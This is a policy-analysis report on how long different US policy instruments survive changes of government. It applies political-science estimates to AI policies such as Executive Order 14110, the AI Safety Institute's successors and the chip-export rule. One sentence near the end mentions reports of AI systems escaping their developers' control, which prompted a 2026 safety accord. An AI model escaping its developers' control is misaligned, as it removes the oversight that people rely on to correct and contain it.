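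Repeated votes make the estimate harder to interpret, because advocates who lose narrowly can seek another vote. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method to study whether advocates seek another vote after referendums on preserving land, and whether they then succeed. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains that a later difference between places that narrowly approved a measure and places that narrowly rejected one can reflect later votes as well as the original one.

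Freitas-Groff's figure of over 40 points allows for these further attempts. He also estimated that a successful campaign would have an effect of about 60 points if nobody would otherwise try again. This estimate assumes that passing a measure has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one. The higher figure is more relevant to an AI policy with a single determined sponsor, while the lower figure suits one that several groups would keep proposing.

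Close votes are weaker evidence about popular policies, which might have passed later anyway. Freitas-Groff used a simulation to address this and found that, for policies with more than 55% support, the effect of passage after 100 years was about 25% smaller, which would reduce 40 points to about 30. His results from states that require more than a simple majority were broadly similar but imprecise. He concluded that the effect for widely supported policies is either about the same or somewhat smaller.

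The result is harder to apply to executive action. Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because people stop thinking about an issue after a referendum and few try to reopen it. A new president can revoke an order alone, and has staff who review the previous president's orders whether or not the public remembers them. AI policy may also stay in the news, and Freitas-Groff found less persistence for policies that attracted more interest. He found similar persistence in smaller samples of congressional and foreign decisions, although bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form.

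Even good data on how often presidents revoke orders would not show what would have happened without those orders. An order might last 20 years because every president wanted it, in which case the next president would probably have issued it if the first had not.

### Matching the quantity to the question

| Question about the testing office | Quantity to estimate |
|---|---|
| Will it be able to test models in 2035? | Functional survival to 2035 |
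| Could a friendly government restart it without a new law? | Formal survival |
| Would creating it now make a working office in 2035 more likely? | Counterfactual persistence in 2035 |
| How many extra years of testing would creating it now provide? | Counterfactual persistence, added up over the years |
| Would a statute usually last longer than an executive order? | Half-lives, if the definitions match and the hazards follow similar patterns |

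An analyst choosing a goal usually needs to multiply a policy's counterfactual persistence by how much the effort would raise the chance of adoption. Suppose a popular policy has an 80% chance of being in force in 2035 if Congress adopts it now and 70% if it does not, while a neglected policy has chances of 50% and 10%. Adoption raises the neglected policy's chance by 40 percentage points and the popular policy's by only 10, even though the popular policy is more likely to be in force in 2035.

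## How long executive orders, laws, programmes and agencies have lasted

For each instrument, the survival formula requires the ordinary yearly hazard, *h*, and the chance, *r*, that a hostile turnover leads to repeal. Political scientists have estimated quantities close to these for American executive orders and agencies. They know less about spending programmes and statutes, and the evidence on regulations and treaties is little more than counts and individual cases.

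### Executive orders

Executive orders are easy to track because the federal government publishes tables that record whether a later president amended or revoked each one. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) applied survival analysis to the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. The data supported her theory that an order's lifespan depends partly on fixed features, such as whether the other party controlled Congress when the president signed it, and partly on the later political climate. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she adds that orders presidents create in conflict with Congress last longer, which she attributes to their higher quality and the wider agreement behind them.

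Presidents can also change an order without revoking it. According to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*, presidents later altered half of the orders issued from 1949 to 2013. They amended 21%, revoked 31% and superseded 9%. These figures add up to more than half because some orders were changed in more than one way. Most amendments were modest, and fewer than 1% in effect rewrote the order.

The manuscript also reports that presidents alter fewer orders when they face high public disapproval or a hostile or cohesive Congress. These restraints are usually weak just after a hostile turnover, because the new president tends to have majorities in both chambers and to be more popular than later in the term.

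Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected Thrower's data and extended them to nearly 6,500 orders from 1937 to January 2021. They set aside ceremonial orders, such as those that create awards or rename buildings, and found that presidents never revoked 74% of the rest. The average chance that a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term, which could be the signer's own second term, was 11%. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the opposing party, and about 3 points higher if the signer's party had controlled Congress at the time of signing.

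The 4.5-point difference is the closest thing to an estimate of *r* for executive orders. If about half of the orders met an opposing president in the next term, the 11% average combines rates of roughly 9% under friendly presidents and 13% under opposing ones. That difference corresponds to an *r* of about 5%, close to the figure from Lewis's data for an agency that spends four years under a president of the other party.

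Presidents of the signer's own party made most revocations of executive orders, and in 29% of cases the signer revoked the order. Many of these revocations were probably replacements, since a president can update a policy by revoking the old order and issuing a new one. A replacement may leave the policy as strong as before, so an analyst who counts every revocation as the end of a policy will overstate the ordinary hazard to functional survival.

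### Orders whose results are hard to undo

Lowande and Poznansky mainly studied whether an order's results make revoking it pointless. They call an outcome immutable if the order gives up something the government cannot easily recover (such as land or secret information), moves or alters property, or assigns assets or staff to a specific purpose. About 41% of the orders had immutable outcomes. Presidents later revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of the others. With controls for political conditions, the difference in the chance of revocation during the next term was about 6.6 percentage points.

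Donald Trump's wall on the Mexican border shows how an order's results can make it hard to reverse. Joe Biden paused construction in 2021, but miles of barrier were already standing, and the pause meant cancelling contracts and changing the government's position in court cases over land. Lowande and Poznansky also describe presidents who tried and failed to undo their predecessors' decisions on detaining suspected terrorists, siting embassies and giving surplus military equipment to the police. A change of party seemed to raise the risk of reversal mainly for orders whose results could be undone, but the estimate was too uncertain to establish a difference between these and other orders.

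Under their definition, an order to build a secure site for testing AI models would have an immutable outcome, but an order to form an AI task force would not, because a task force mostly produces recommendations. An order to set up a testing office with its own staff might also qualify. However, the classification depends on what an order does, not on how hard it would be to reverse. An order that set aside land in Nevada for target practice counts as immutable even though the government later used the land for something else. Specialist staff can leave an office within months, so giving the testing office the lower revocation rate would be risky.

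The coding also has some error. Lowande and Poznansky classified 63% of the orders by searching their titles for set phrases, and in a test sample the two researchers agreed on 89% of cases. Orders with immutable outcomes were the majority until the early 1950s but have made up about one in five since the Reagan administration.

### Why a 24-year half-life is only an illustration

If 11% of orders end in each four-year term, 89% survive it. Half of the orders have ended after *n* terms when

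0.89ⁿ = 1/2, so *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.89, or about 5.9 terms.

A constant revocation risk of 11% per term would give orders a half-life of roughly 24 years, but the risk cannot be constant over an order's whole life. Franklin Roosevelt signed about 30% of the orders in the main sample. At 11% per term, only about one in ten of his orders would still have been in force in 2021, and most orders from the 1950s and 1960s would also have been revoked. Presidents have revoked only 26% of the whole sample. Either the risk drops sharply after the first few years, or most orders never face much risk. The 11% covers only the period from about one to seven years after signing, and it averages over friendly and hostile successors.

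Long formal survival is also weak evidence that a policy is working. In their supplement to *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky describe a 1986 order in which Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 earlier ones, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. The White House said at the time that the orders were obsolete or inactive, so a measure of functional survival would have counted them as ended much earlier. Without Reagan's order, the share of orders ever revoked would fall from about 25% to 19%.

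Lowande and Poznansky looked at a single term partly because the results of survival models of these data depend heavily on the choice of variables and other details of the model. They corrected coding errors in Thrower's data, including 65 orders with the wrong revoking president, and her main results looked broadly similar afterwards. Changing the control variables mattered much more. It could give each of the main political variables a positive effect, a negative effect or no clear effect. The results held up best for disagreement between the president who signed an order and the one in office later.

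They suspect that the problem comes partly from wrongly assuming that each order's fate is independent of the others. One order can revoke dozens of others, and a president who revokes a policy may also have to revoke a chain of amendments to it. A dataset of thousands of orders therefore contains much less information than its size suggests, so the direction of the turnover effect is more reliable than any exact estimate of the yearly hazard.

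### Signs that reversals have become more common

Averages that start in 1937 may understate the current risk of reversal. Laine's doctoral dissertation, *Left, Right, Left* (2026), examined 8,304 executive orders and presidential memoranda, which are similar but less formal, from 1945 to 2025. Laine found a break in 1995, after which presidents used reversals more to fight over values and identity and less to solve practical problems. In a survival model, the strongest predictors of reversal were the policy's age, its earlier reversals and the directive's visibility.

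None of these three predictors measures who won the election, which suggests that an analyst should study the policy as closely as the polls. An obscure order on how agencies buy AI software will probably last longer than a prominent one on political bias in chatbots, even if the same president signed both in the same week.

New presidents have varied greatly in how many of their predecessors' executive orders they revoke early on. *Between Two Fires* counts 25 Clinton orders that George W. Bush revoked in his first year, nine Bush orders that Barack Obama rescinded in 2009, and 11 Obama orders that Trump revoked after taking office in 2017. Obama had signed nearly 280 orders, so those 11 were about 4% of his total. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Most of the 78 were executive orders, and Biden had signed 162 executive orders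 in total, so Trump rescinded at least about a quarter of them that day.

An *r* of 5% fits the 2017 transition reasonably well but is far too low for 2025. For an order on a subject the parties dispute, it would be sensible to run the screen at both 5% and a much higher value, such as 50%.

Because Lowande and Poznansky's data end in January 2021, "never revoked" also includes orders that presidents revoked soon afterwards. One of their examples of durable executive action is Bill Clinton's work on environmental justice, which had survived opposition from both Bush and Trump. Trump revoked Clinton's order on the subject in January 2025, almost 31 years after Clinton signed it.

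### Federal programmes

Federal programmes, such as grant schemes, usually depend on Congress for their money. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell traced 2,059 of them between 1971 and 2003. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist, summarised their results in an interview for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. In each of its first ten years, a programme has about a 1% chance of being terminated outright and a 4–5% chance of either ending or changing form. About 15% of programmes end within 20 years. Those that survive the first decade or so are much more likely to continue unchanged.

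If programmes had a constant 1% risk of ending each year, 18% would end within 20 years, so the reported 15% fits a risk that falls with age. The combined risk of ending or changing form, 4–5% a year, is more relevant to whether a programme keeps doing its job. At that rate, 34–40% of programmes end or change form within ten years, while about 10% end outright. Some of the changes will be harmless, but an AI testing programme that Congress merged into a general computing fund might keep its budget and stop testing.

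Berry, Burden and Howell found that programmes face more risk when the party make-up of Congress differs substantially from that of the Congress that created them. The change of power that threatens a programme may therefore come at a midterm election, while the president stays in office. An AI programme that Democrats created in 2022 faced a Republican House from 2023, two years before it faced a Republican president.

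How Congress pays for a programme also seems to affect how long it lasts. In the same Niskanen Center broadcast, Stuart Kasdin reported that programmes survive better if they use the tax code or are entitlements, which pay everyone who qualifies without a yearly vote on the amount. A testing office would normally depend on yearly appropriations, so opponents would have a chance to cut it every year.

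Patashnik argues that, to last, a policy needs organised groups with a reason to defend it. Policies last longer when companies or consumers make investments that depend on them, and they tend to be less durable when they impose large costs on a few groups and spread small benefits among many people. Strict safety testing fits the second description, since a handful of AI developers would bear most of the costs while the whole public shared the benefits. It would be more likely to last if insurers or large customers came to rely on the test results.

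### Agencies

The 3.8% yearly hazard and 18-year half-life given earlier come from Lewis's study of federal agencies. (Lewis reports that 62% of the agencies ended, but 251 out of 426 is 59%.) Lewis could also compare two instruments directly, because statutes created some of the agencies and executive action created others. After allowing for political conditions and some other agency features, Lewis found that statutory agencies were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Herbert Kaufman's earlier work had found no difference.

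Suppose the testing office has a hazard of 5% a year if the executive creates it and 2.5% if a statute does. Its half-life would be 14 years in the first case and 28 in the second, and its chance of lasting eight years would be 67% and 82%.

Agencies were also about twice as likely to end when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. Lewis's explanation is that an agency's defenders are more likely to hold one of the branches under divided government. A change of party in the House had no clear effect by itself. If the president's party loses its majority in a midterm election, agencies should therefore be safer for the following two years, mainly because control is then divided.

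The largest effect came from a complete switch, in which one party controlled the government when the agency began and the other party controls it now. This was associated with the 236% rise in the hazard mentioned earlier, but agencies in this position were only about 20% less likely to last 10 years and 25% less likely to last 30. The two results are compatible because most agencies survive even a large increase in a small risk. If a hazard of 1% a year rises by 236% to about 3.4%, ten-year survival falls from 90% to 71%, or by about a fifth.

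Some risks to agencies were unrelated to a change of party. The hazard in wartime was about two and a half times the peacetime level, as presidents reorganised the government for the war effort. Screens that include a military conflict with China should therefore use a higher *h* in that scenario. However, many of the agencies that ended in wartime were reorganised, and their staff and work may have continued elsewhere.

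Lewis's data stop in 1997 and exclude advisory bodies and offices too small to appear in the government's official manual. A new AI testing team inside a larger department might not have qualified, and would probably be easier to close than the agencies Lewis studied.

### Statutes

Congress seldom repeals an important law. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015), Ragusa and Birkhead identified 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about one every 18 months. They searched historical newspapers and reference books because no government publication lists repeals (Jordan Ragusa, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, LegBranch, 2015).

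Repeals were most likely when a united party had just regained its majority. They were also more likely after voters had removed the coalition that passed the law, according to LegBranch, and less likely when the House and Senate were ideologically far apart. In their later book *Congress in Reverse*, Ragusa and Birkhead apply the argument to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law known as Obamacare. Republicans won the presidency and both chambers in 2016 after campaigning against the law for years, but they failed to repeal it because they disagreed among themselves. An estimate of *r* for a statute therefore has to include the chance that the hostile party both wins and is united, which is lower than the chance that it wins.

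The risk also depends on a law's age. In earlier work on landmark laws from 1951 to 2006, Ragusa reported that the chance of repeal rises for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then falls steadily (*The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, LegBranch, 2010). Carpenter and Lewis found a similar pattern for agencies, but with a peak at about five years.

The timing of the peak affects comparisons between early and late AI arrival. If Congress passes an AI testing law in 2027 and the law follows Ragusa's pattern, its yearly risk of repeal will be highest around 2037. If the law is needed in 2032, it has to survive only the earlier part of the rise, whereas if it is needed in 2047, it has to survive the peak as well, though its yearly risk should be falling by then.

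According to the political science blog Good Authority, Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress removed at least one major provision. By this standard, the Affordable Care Act appears to count as repealed, because Congress later removed a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control costs. Yet the law remains in force, and millions of people still get their insurance through it. By contrast, an AI statute could keep most of its provisions but lose the one that requires testing.

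Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied a different outcome, how long significant laws stay in their original form before Congress strengthens or weakens them. They argue that this depends on conditions at enactment, especially whether control of government was divided and how far the House and Senate disagreed. They also expected complex laws to change more often because legislators are less sure what those laws will do, and this probably applies to laws on AI. But the study counts strengthening as a change, so its results cannot be used as a death rate for laws. If Congress gave the testing office more power in 2030, the original law would count as changed even though its purpose had succeeded.

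A law's risk of repeal also depends more on how its votes were split between the parties than on how many it received. Patashnik reports a finding by Ragusa and Birkhead that a law backed by the whole majority party and none of the minority is more likely to be repealed than one backed by half of each party.

### Regulations and treaties

The clearest numbers on regulations come from the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress cancel a recent regulation by a simple majority in each chamber, without the 60 votes usually needed in the Senate. The president can veto a cancellation, so the act does little against regulations that the president supports. Congress cancelled 20 regulations under the act up to the end of 2024: one in 2001, 16 in 2017 and 2018, and three in 2021. Each time, a new president had recently replaced one from the other party, and the new president's party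 held both chambers. Congress cancelled more regulations under the same conditions in 2025.

Federal agencies issue thousands of rules a year, so the average rule faces almost no risk of being overturned under the Congressional Review Act. The risk is mostly to rules finished late in a presidency, because the next Congress can review rules from roughly the last 60 working days of the previous session. An AI rule completed in March of an election year should normally fall outside that period, while one completed in December would fall within it.

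A cancelled rule also cannot return in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law, so counterfactual persistence can be negative. Suppose an agency rushes out an AI testing rule in December, a hostile Congress cancels it, and a friendly president takes office four years later. The new president cannot reissue the rule without a new law, but could have issued it if the agency had waited.

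These cancellations do not give a survival rate for regulations, because agencies and courts also end rules, and a hostile administration can stop enforcing a rule without repealing it.

Research on treaties offers more theory than usable input for a robustness screen. Lowande and Poznansky's review of earlier research notes the argument that formal treaties outlast agreements that a president makes with the approval of ordinary majorities in Congress. It also cites the view that informal agreements are easier to abandon and that breaking a formal promise does more damage to a country's reputation. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so treaties that pass already have wide support.

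The Senate's consent to a treaty does not guarantee that the United States will stay in it. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Both were Republicans, and earlier Republican presidents had signed all three treaties, so a count of hostile turnovers would have missed the risk. The first two treaties lasted about 30 years each, longer than both the five-year and twenty-year waits in the matrix.

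US membership of the Paris climate agreement, which Obama joined without a Senate vote, has followed changes of president much more closely. Trump left the agreement, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. These cases fit the claim that formal treaties last longer, but five well-known withdrawals cannot show how often the United States stays in its international agreements.

### The instruments compared

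The table collects the figures for each instrument. A dash means that the evidence above provides no usable number or direction.

| Instrument | Outcome counted | Survival | Effect of a change of party | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | A president formally revokes it | 89% through the next full term; 74% not revoked by 2021 | Risk of revocation in the next term rises by about 4.5 percentage points | Good records, but models are sensitive and many surviving orders are inactive |
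| Federal programme | It ends outright | About 85% after 20 years | Risk rises with the change in the party make-up of Congress | Large dataset, ending in 2003 |
| Federal programme | It ends or changes form | About 60–66% after 10 years | Same direction | Same data; some changes may be harmless |
| Agency | It closes, or changes name, location and functions together | 41% still running at the end of 1997; half-life of about 18 years | Hazard rises by 67% under a hostile president and 236% after a complete switch | Good for larger agencies, but the data end in 1997 |
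| Statute | Congress repeals it or a major part of it | — | Risk rises when a united party regains its majority | Long record of rare events |
| Regulation | Congress cancels it under the 1996 act | — | All 20 cancellations to 2024 followed a change of party in the White House | Complete count of only one way to end a rule |
| Treaty | The United States withdraws | — | — | Individual cases and theory |

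The table gives no survival rate for statutes because calculating one from the 89 repeals would require the number of major laws that Congress could have repealed. Ragusa's work on landmark laws shows when repeal is most likely, which can help set the shape of a survival curve but not its level. The table gives no turnover effect for treaties because the evidence from the cases is mixed. Voluntary agreements, which have been common in AI policy, are missing from the table because none of these studies covers them. State laws are also missing, although Freitas-Groff's work on referendums provides evidence for some of them.

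The survival figures for executive orders and agencies measure different things, so they do not show that an order is safer than an agency. Presidents never revoked 74% of executive orders, while only 41% of agencies were still running at the end of Lewis's study. But an order stays in force on paper until a president revokes it, even if nobody has used it for decades. An agency needs staff and money every year, and Lewis's count of endings includes some reorganisations.

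The data on executive orders also begin earlier, in 1937 rather than 1971 for the programme data, and include decades when the parties' positions overlapped more than they do now. Ragusa studied landmark laws that opponents remembered for years, whereas many of the thousands of executive orders concern routine administration. A major AI order may have more in common with a landmark law than with the average order.

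The choice between an executive order and a statute would distort the comparison even if the outcome, period and level of importance were the same, because that choice depends partly on how much support a policy has. A president often issues an order because Congress will not pass a bill. Policies that become statutes have already won a majority in both chambers, usually including some of the opposing party, and that support would have helped them survive in any legal form. Some of the apparent durability of statutes therefore comes from support for the policies they contain, so passing an unpopular AI rule as a law would make it less durable than the comparison suggests.

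Lewis's comparison of statutory and executive-created agencies avoids most of the other problems, because both groups appear in the same data under the same definition of termination. It does not avoid this one, because Lewis had no measure of how popular each agency was when it began. Choosing a statute could therefore reduce the hazard by less than the half he reports. An analyst can test whether this matters by running the screen twice, once with the statutory hazard at half the executive one and once with the two equal.

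## What happened to AI policies when power changed hands

Most of the policies behind those survival figures were unrelated to AI. American AI policy has since had one clear test, when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden on 20 January 2025 and inherited AI policies of nearly every legal form. The table shows what had happened to eight of them by 1 December 2026. The dates are documented, but the entries for functional survival are judgements.

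| Policy and starting date | Legal form | Days before its first major change | Formal survival | Functional survival | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 on AI, 30 October 2023 | Executive order | 448 | No | Partly, through finished work | Trump revoked it |
| Reporting duties for AI developers, January 2024 | Part of the same order | About 360 | No | No | They ended with the order |
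| AI Safety Institute, 1 November 2023 | Office in a federal agency | 580 | Yes, under its third name | Partly | The Commerce Department reorganised it |
| AI Safety Institute Consortium, February 2024 | Group of outside organisations run by an agency | About 840 | Yes, renamed | Partly | The agency broadened its purpose |
| Limits on AI chip exports, 13 January 2025 | Regulation | 120 | Yes | No | The Commerce Department stopped enforcing them |
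| Order on AI data centres, 14 January 2025 | Executive order | 190 | No | Partly | Trump revoked it |
| National AI Initiative Act, 1 January 2021 | Statute | None in 2,160 days | Yes | Mostly | – |
| Company safety commitments, 21 July 2023 | Voluntary agreement | None in 1,229 days | No legal force to lose | Unclear | – |

### The parts of Executive Order 14110

Biden's order was the broadest American policy on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it in one line among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. Revoking the order did not automatically undo what agencies had done under it. Trump separately told two senior advisers to review all such actions and to rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate.

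The reporting duties disappeared completely. They had required companies training models above a very high threshold of computing power to tell the government about the training and share their safety test results. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make this reporting routine. The bureau had not finished the regulation when Biden left office, so the new administration had no regulation to repeal.

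Work that agencies had finished under Biden's executive order on AI lasted better. The Biden White House reported in October 2024 that agencies had completed more than 100 of the order's tasks. One result was guidance on the risks of generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. NIST kept the guidance on its website after Trump revoked the order, and companies that had already built it into their procedures had no reason to stop using it. However, the Trump administration did rewrite the rules for the government's own use of AI, which agencies had to follow every day.

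Trump's revocation of Biden's order left an older, related policy in place. Biden's order had amended a 2015 order in which Barack Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. When Trump notified Congress of the revocation in March 2025, he added that Obama's emergency remained in effect. By then, the emergency had lasted nearly ten years under three presidents.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

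The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test advanced models and carry out parts of Biden's order. The institute stayed open when Trump revoked the order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and FedScoop described its main role as "more or less the same".

The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, probably because Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the same order led the Pentagon to rename its AI office in November, with existing programmes due to continue uninterrupted. An analyst who counted every new name as an ending would have recorded that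 the institute ended twice, when at least one of those changes was probably only a change in terminology.

CAISSI's official mission still includes voluntary testing agreements with AI developers and evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The emphasis differs from that of the AI Safety Institute, though the two missions overlap heavily.

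The testing continued after the first renaming. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its staff examine models before release. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to fit the new administration's policies.

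CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In July, the AI policy publication Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that a loan from a federal technology fund had raised the total to about $15 million. Britain's equivalent institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

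The centre lost independence and influence. The White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. But the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the ban either came late in the month or had exceptions.

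By November CAISSI still had no permanent head. Two former officials said in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A few weeks earlier, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some observers told the Associated Press that this would politicise the findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more prominence and money.

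The institute therefore survived if its job was to give the government some ability to test advanced models, but not if its job was to test every major model before release and publish the results. The developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. This is weak evidence about how much testing the centre did, since some results may be classified, but it suggests that the centre's work had little visible effect.

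Congress may write the centre into law. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bipartisan bill that would do so and authorise $20 million a year. Judging by the earlier evidence about agencies, this should make the centre less likely to be closed. It would not by itself stop a White House from choosing the director or keeping the reports private.

### An export rule that exists but does nothing

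The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the export rule in the last week of Biden's term. It extended controls on advanced AI chips and added controls on some models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

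The department never completed the rescission. After Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for a ruling, GAO found that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations because the department had not taken the formal steps to remove it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO also treated the decision not to enforce the rule as a rule itself, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

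This regulation's main requirements were never enforced, though it would count as a success if measured by formal survival. The procedures that protect a regulation from quick repeal protected only its text, and the new administration got the result it wanted by issuing a press release.

### A statute, some promises and a state law

The National AI Initiative Act coordinates federal AI research and supports a network of research institutes. Congress passed it as part of a large defence bill, overriding a veto that Trump had issued over other parts of the bill. The act has remained law through the changes of president in 2021 and 2025. At least part of its work has also continued, as the National Science Foundation announced another $100 million for AI research institutes in July 2025. The initiative still faces a risk unrelated to elections, because the act ends it on 1 January 2031.

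The act's durability is poor evidence that a statute on AI safety would last. The act mostly funds research, which both parties support, and it places almost no burden on AI companies.

The company commitments of 2023 are the hardest to code. Seven companies, later joined by others, promised Biden that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and share information about risks. The promises were to last until regulations covered roughly the same issues, which has not happened. Companies could leave without announcing it, and those that test their models today could be doing so because of the promise, their customers or fear of a lawsuit.

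Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's frontier AI law in September 2025, after that year's presidential transition. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. No change of party in California has threatened it, but federal action might. Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and members of Congress drafted a bill that would override some of them. Transformer reported that the override provision lost the bill most of its Democratic support and left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. An analyst screening a state law therefore has to track federal elections too.

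### Why Biden's order ended so quickly

Trump revoked Biden's AI order at once, although Lowande and Poznansky's data imply that an average order has only about a 13% risk of revocation when an opposing president serves the next term. The difference may be because recent presidents reverse more orders, because this order was unusually visible, or because it consisted mostly of continuing rules that were easy to undo.

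Trump revoked 67 of Biden's 162 executive orders (41%) and 11 memoranda in one day, compared with about 4% of Obama's executive orders in 2017. He added a second batch in March, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. At a rate of 41%, any particular Biden order had a nearly even chance of being revoked, so the revocation of the AI order needs less special explanation.

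The 41% figure overstates how much policy ended. Eight of the orders dealt with the COVID-19 pandemic, and another had set up a commission on the Supreme Court that finished its work in 2021. In three more, Biden had revoked earlier presidential actions, including several of Trump's. The count is also mostly evidence about Trump's second term, and gives little indication of whether the next president will behave the same way.

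Direct evidence supports visibility, because the Republicans had announced their plans. Their 2024 platform promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous executive order" (The National, 2026). Few executive orders are mentioned in a party platform, and a forecaster who read the platform in July 2024 would have been right to put the chance of revocation after a Republican victory far above 41%.

Presidents did not revoke orders from the other party simply because they concerned AI. In 2019 Trump signed an order to promote American leadership in AI, and Biden left it in force for his whole term. The order attracted little attention and matched Biden's aims on research. It also set continuing priorities and committed few assets, so its survival suggests that an order of this kind is reasonably safe from revocation if the other party does not object to it.

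Comparing the parts of Biden's order gives some support to the idea that commitments matter. The reporting duties, which were continuing rules, ended at once, while the published guidance and the institute, which had staff and a budget, lasted longer, as Lowande and Poznansky's work on immutable outcomes would predict. But the parts also faced different levels of opposition. Republicans objected to the duties on companies, whereas OpenAI asked for more support for the testing centre in 2026.

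The order on data centres set aside federal land for large AI facilities, and few voters had heard of it. Trump revoked it after 190 days, yet his administration continued to offer federal sites for data centres. The order was as easy to revoke as the more famous one, but its goal had support in both parties.

The count covers 162 orders on every subject, so the evidence can distinguish a general rise in reversals from anything specific to AI. Biden's main AI order was well known and also imposed continuing rules, so the evidence cannot separate the effects of those two features. A proper test would need well-known orders that committed assets and obscure ones that imposed rules on companies.

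### Changes that no election explains

The European Union postponed an important part of its AI Act without any comparable change of power. It delayed the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were running late, and businesses and several governments argued that the rules would hold back European industry.

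The European Parliament moved to the right in the 2024 election, which may have made the delay easier, but the same centre-right group remained the largest. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when it proposed the act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay in 2025. A model in which policies weaken only when a rival party takes power would have predicted almost no risk to the duties, yet they were delayed by 16 months. That delay would matter a great deal if advanced AI arrived in 2027.

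American policy also changed direction under a single president. Trump revoked Biden's order and campaigned against regulation, then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had backed away from an expected order the month before over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. It also rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

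The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls the order a significant shift, while the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents it as the latest in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity. Later in June, the administration went beyond its voluntary scheme by blocking Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. It lifted the block after nearly three weeks.

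In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside evaluator and put an independent board committee in charge. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement names no common evaluator or testing method, and the administration has not explained how it will check compliance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

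The accord brought back something close to the 2023 commitments, from the party that had dismissed Biden's approach as harmful, though Trump still opposed binding rules. Executive Order 14409 likewise replaced part of the lost reporting duties with a voluntary arrangement, 498 days after those duties ended. This matters for counterfactual persistence because, if frightening incidents push either party towards testing, an early testing policy may bring testing forward by only a few years, and repeal may remove it for only a few years.

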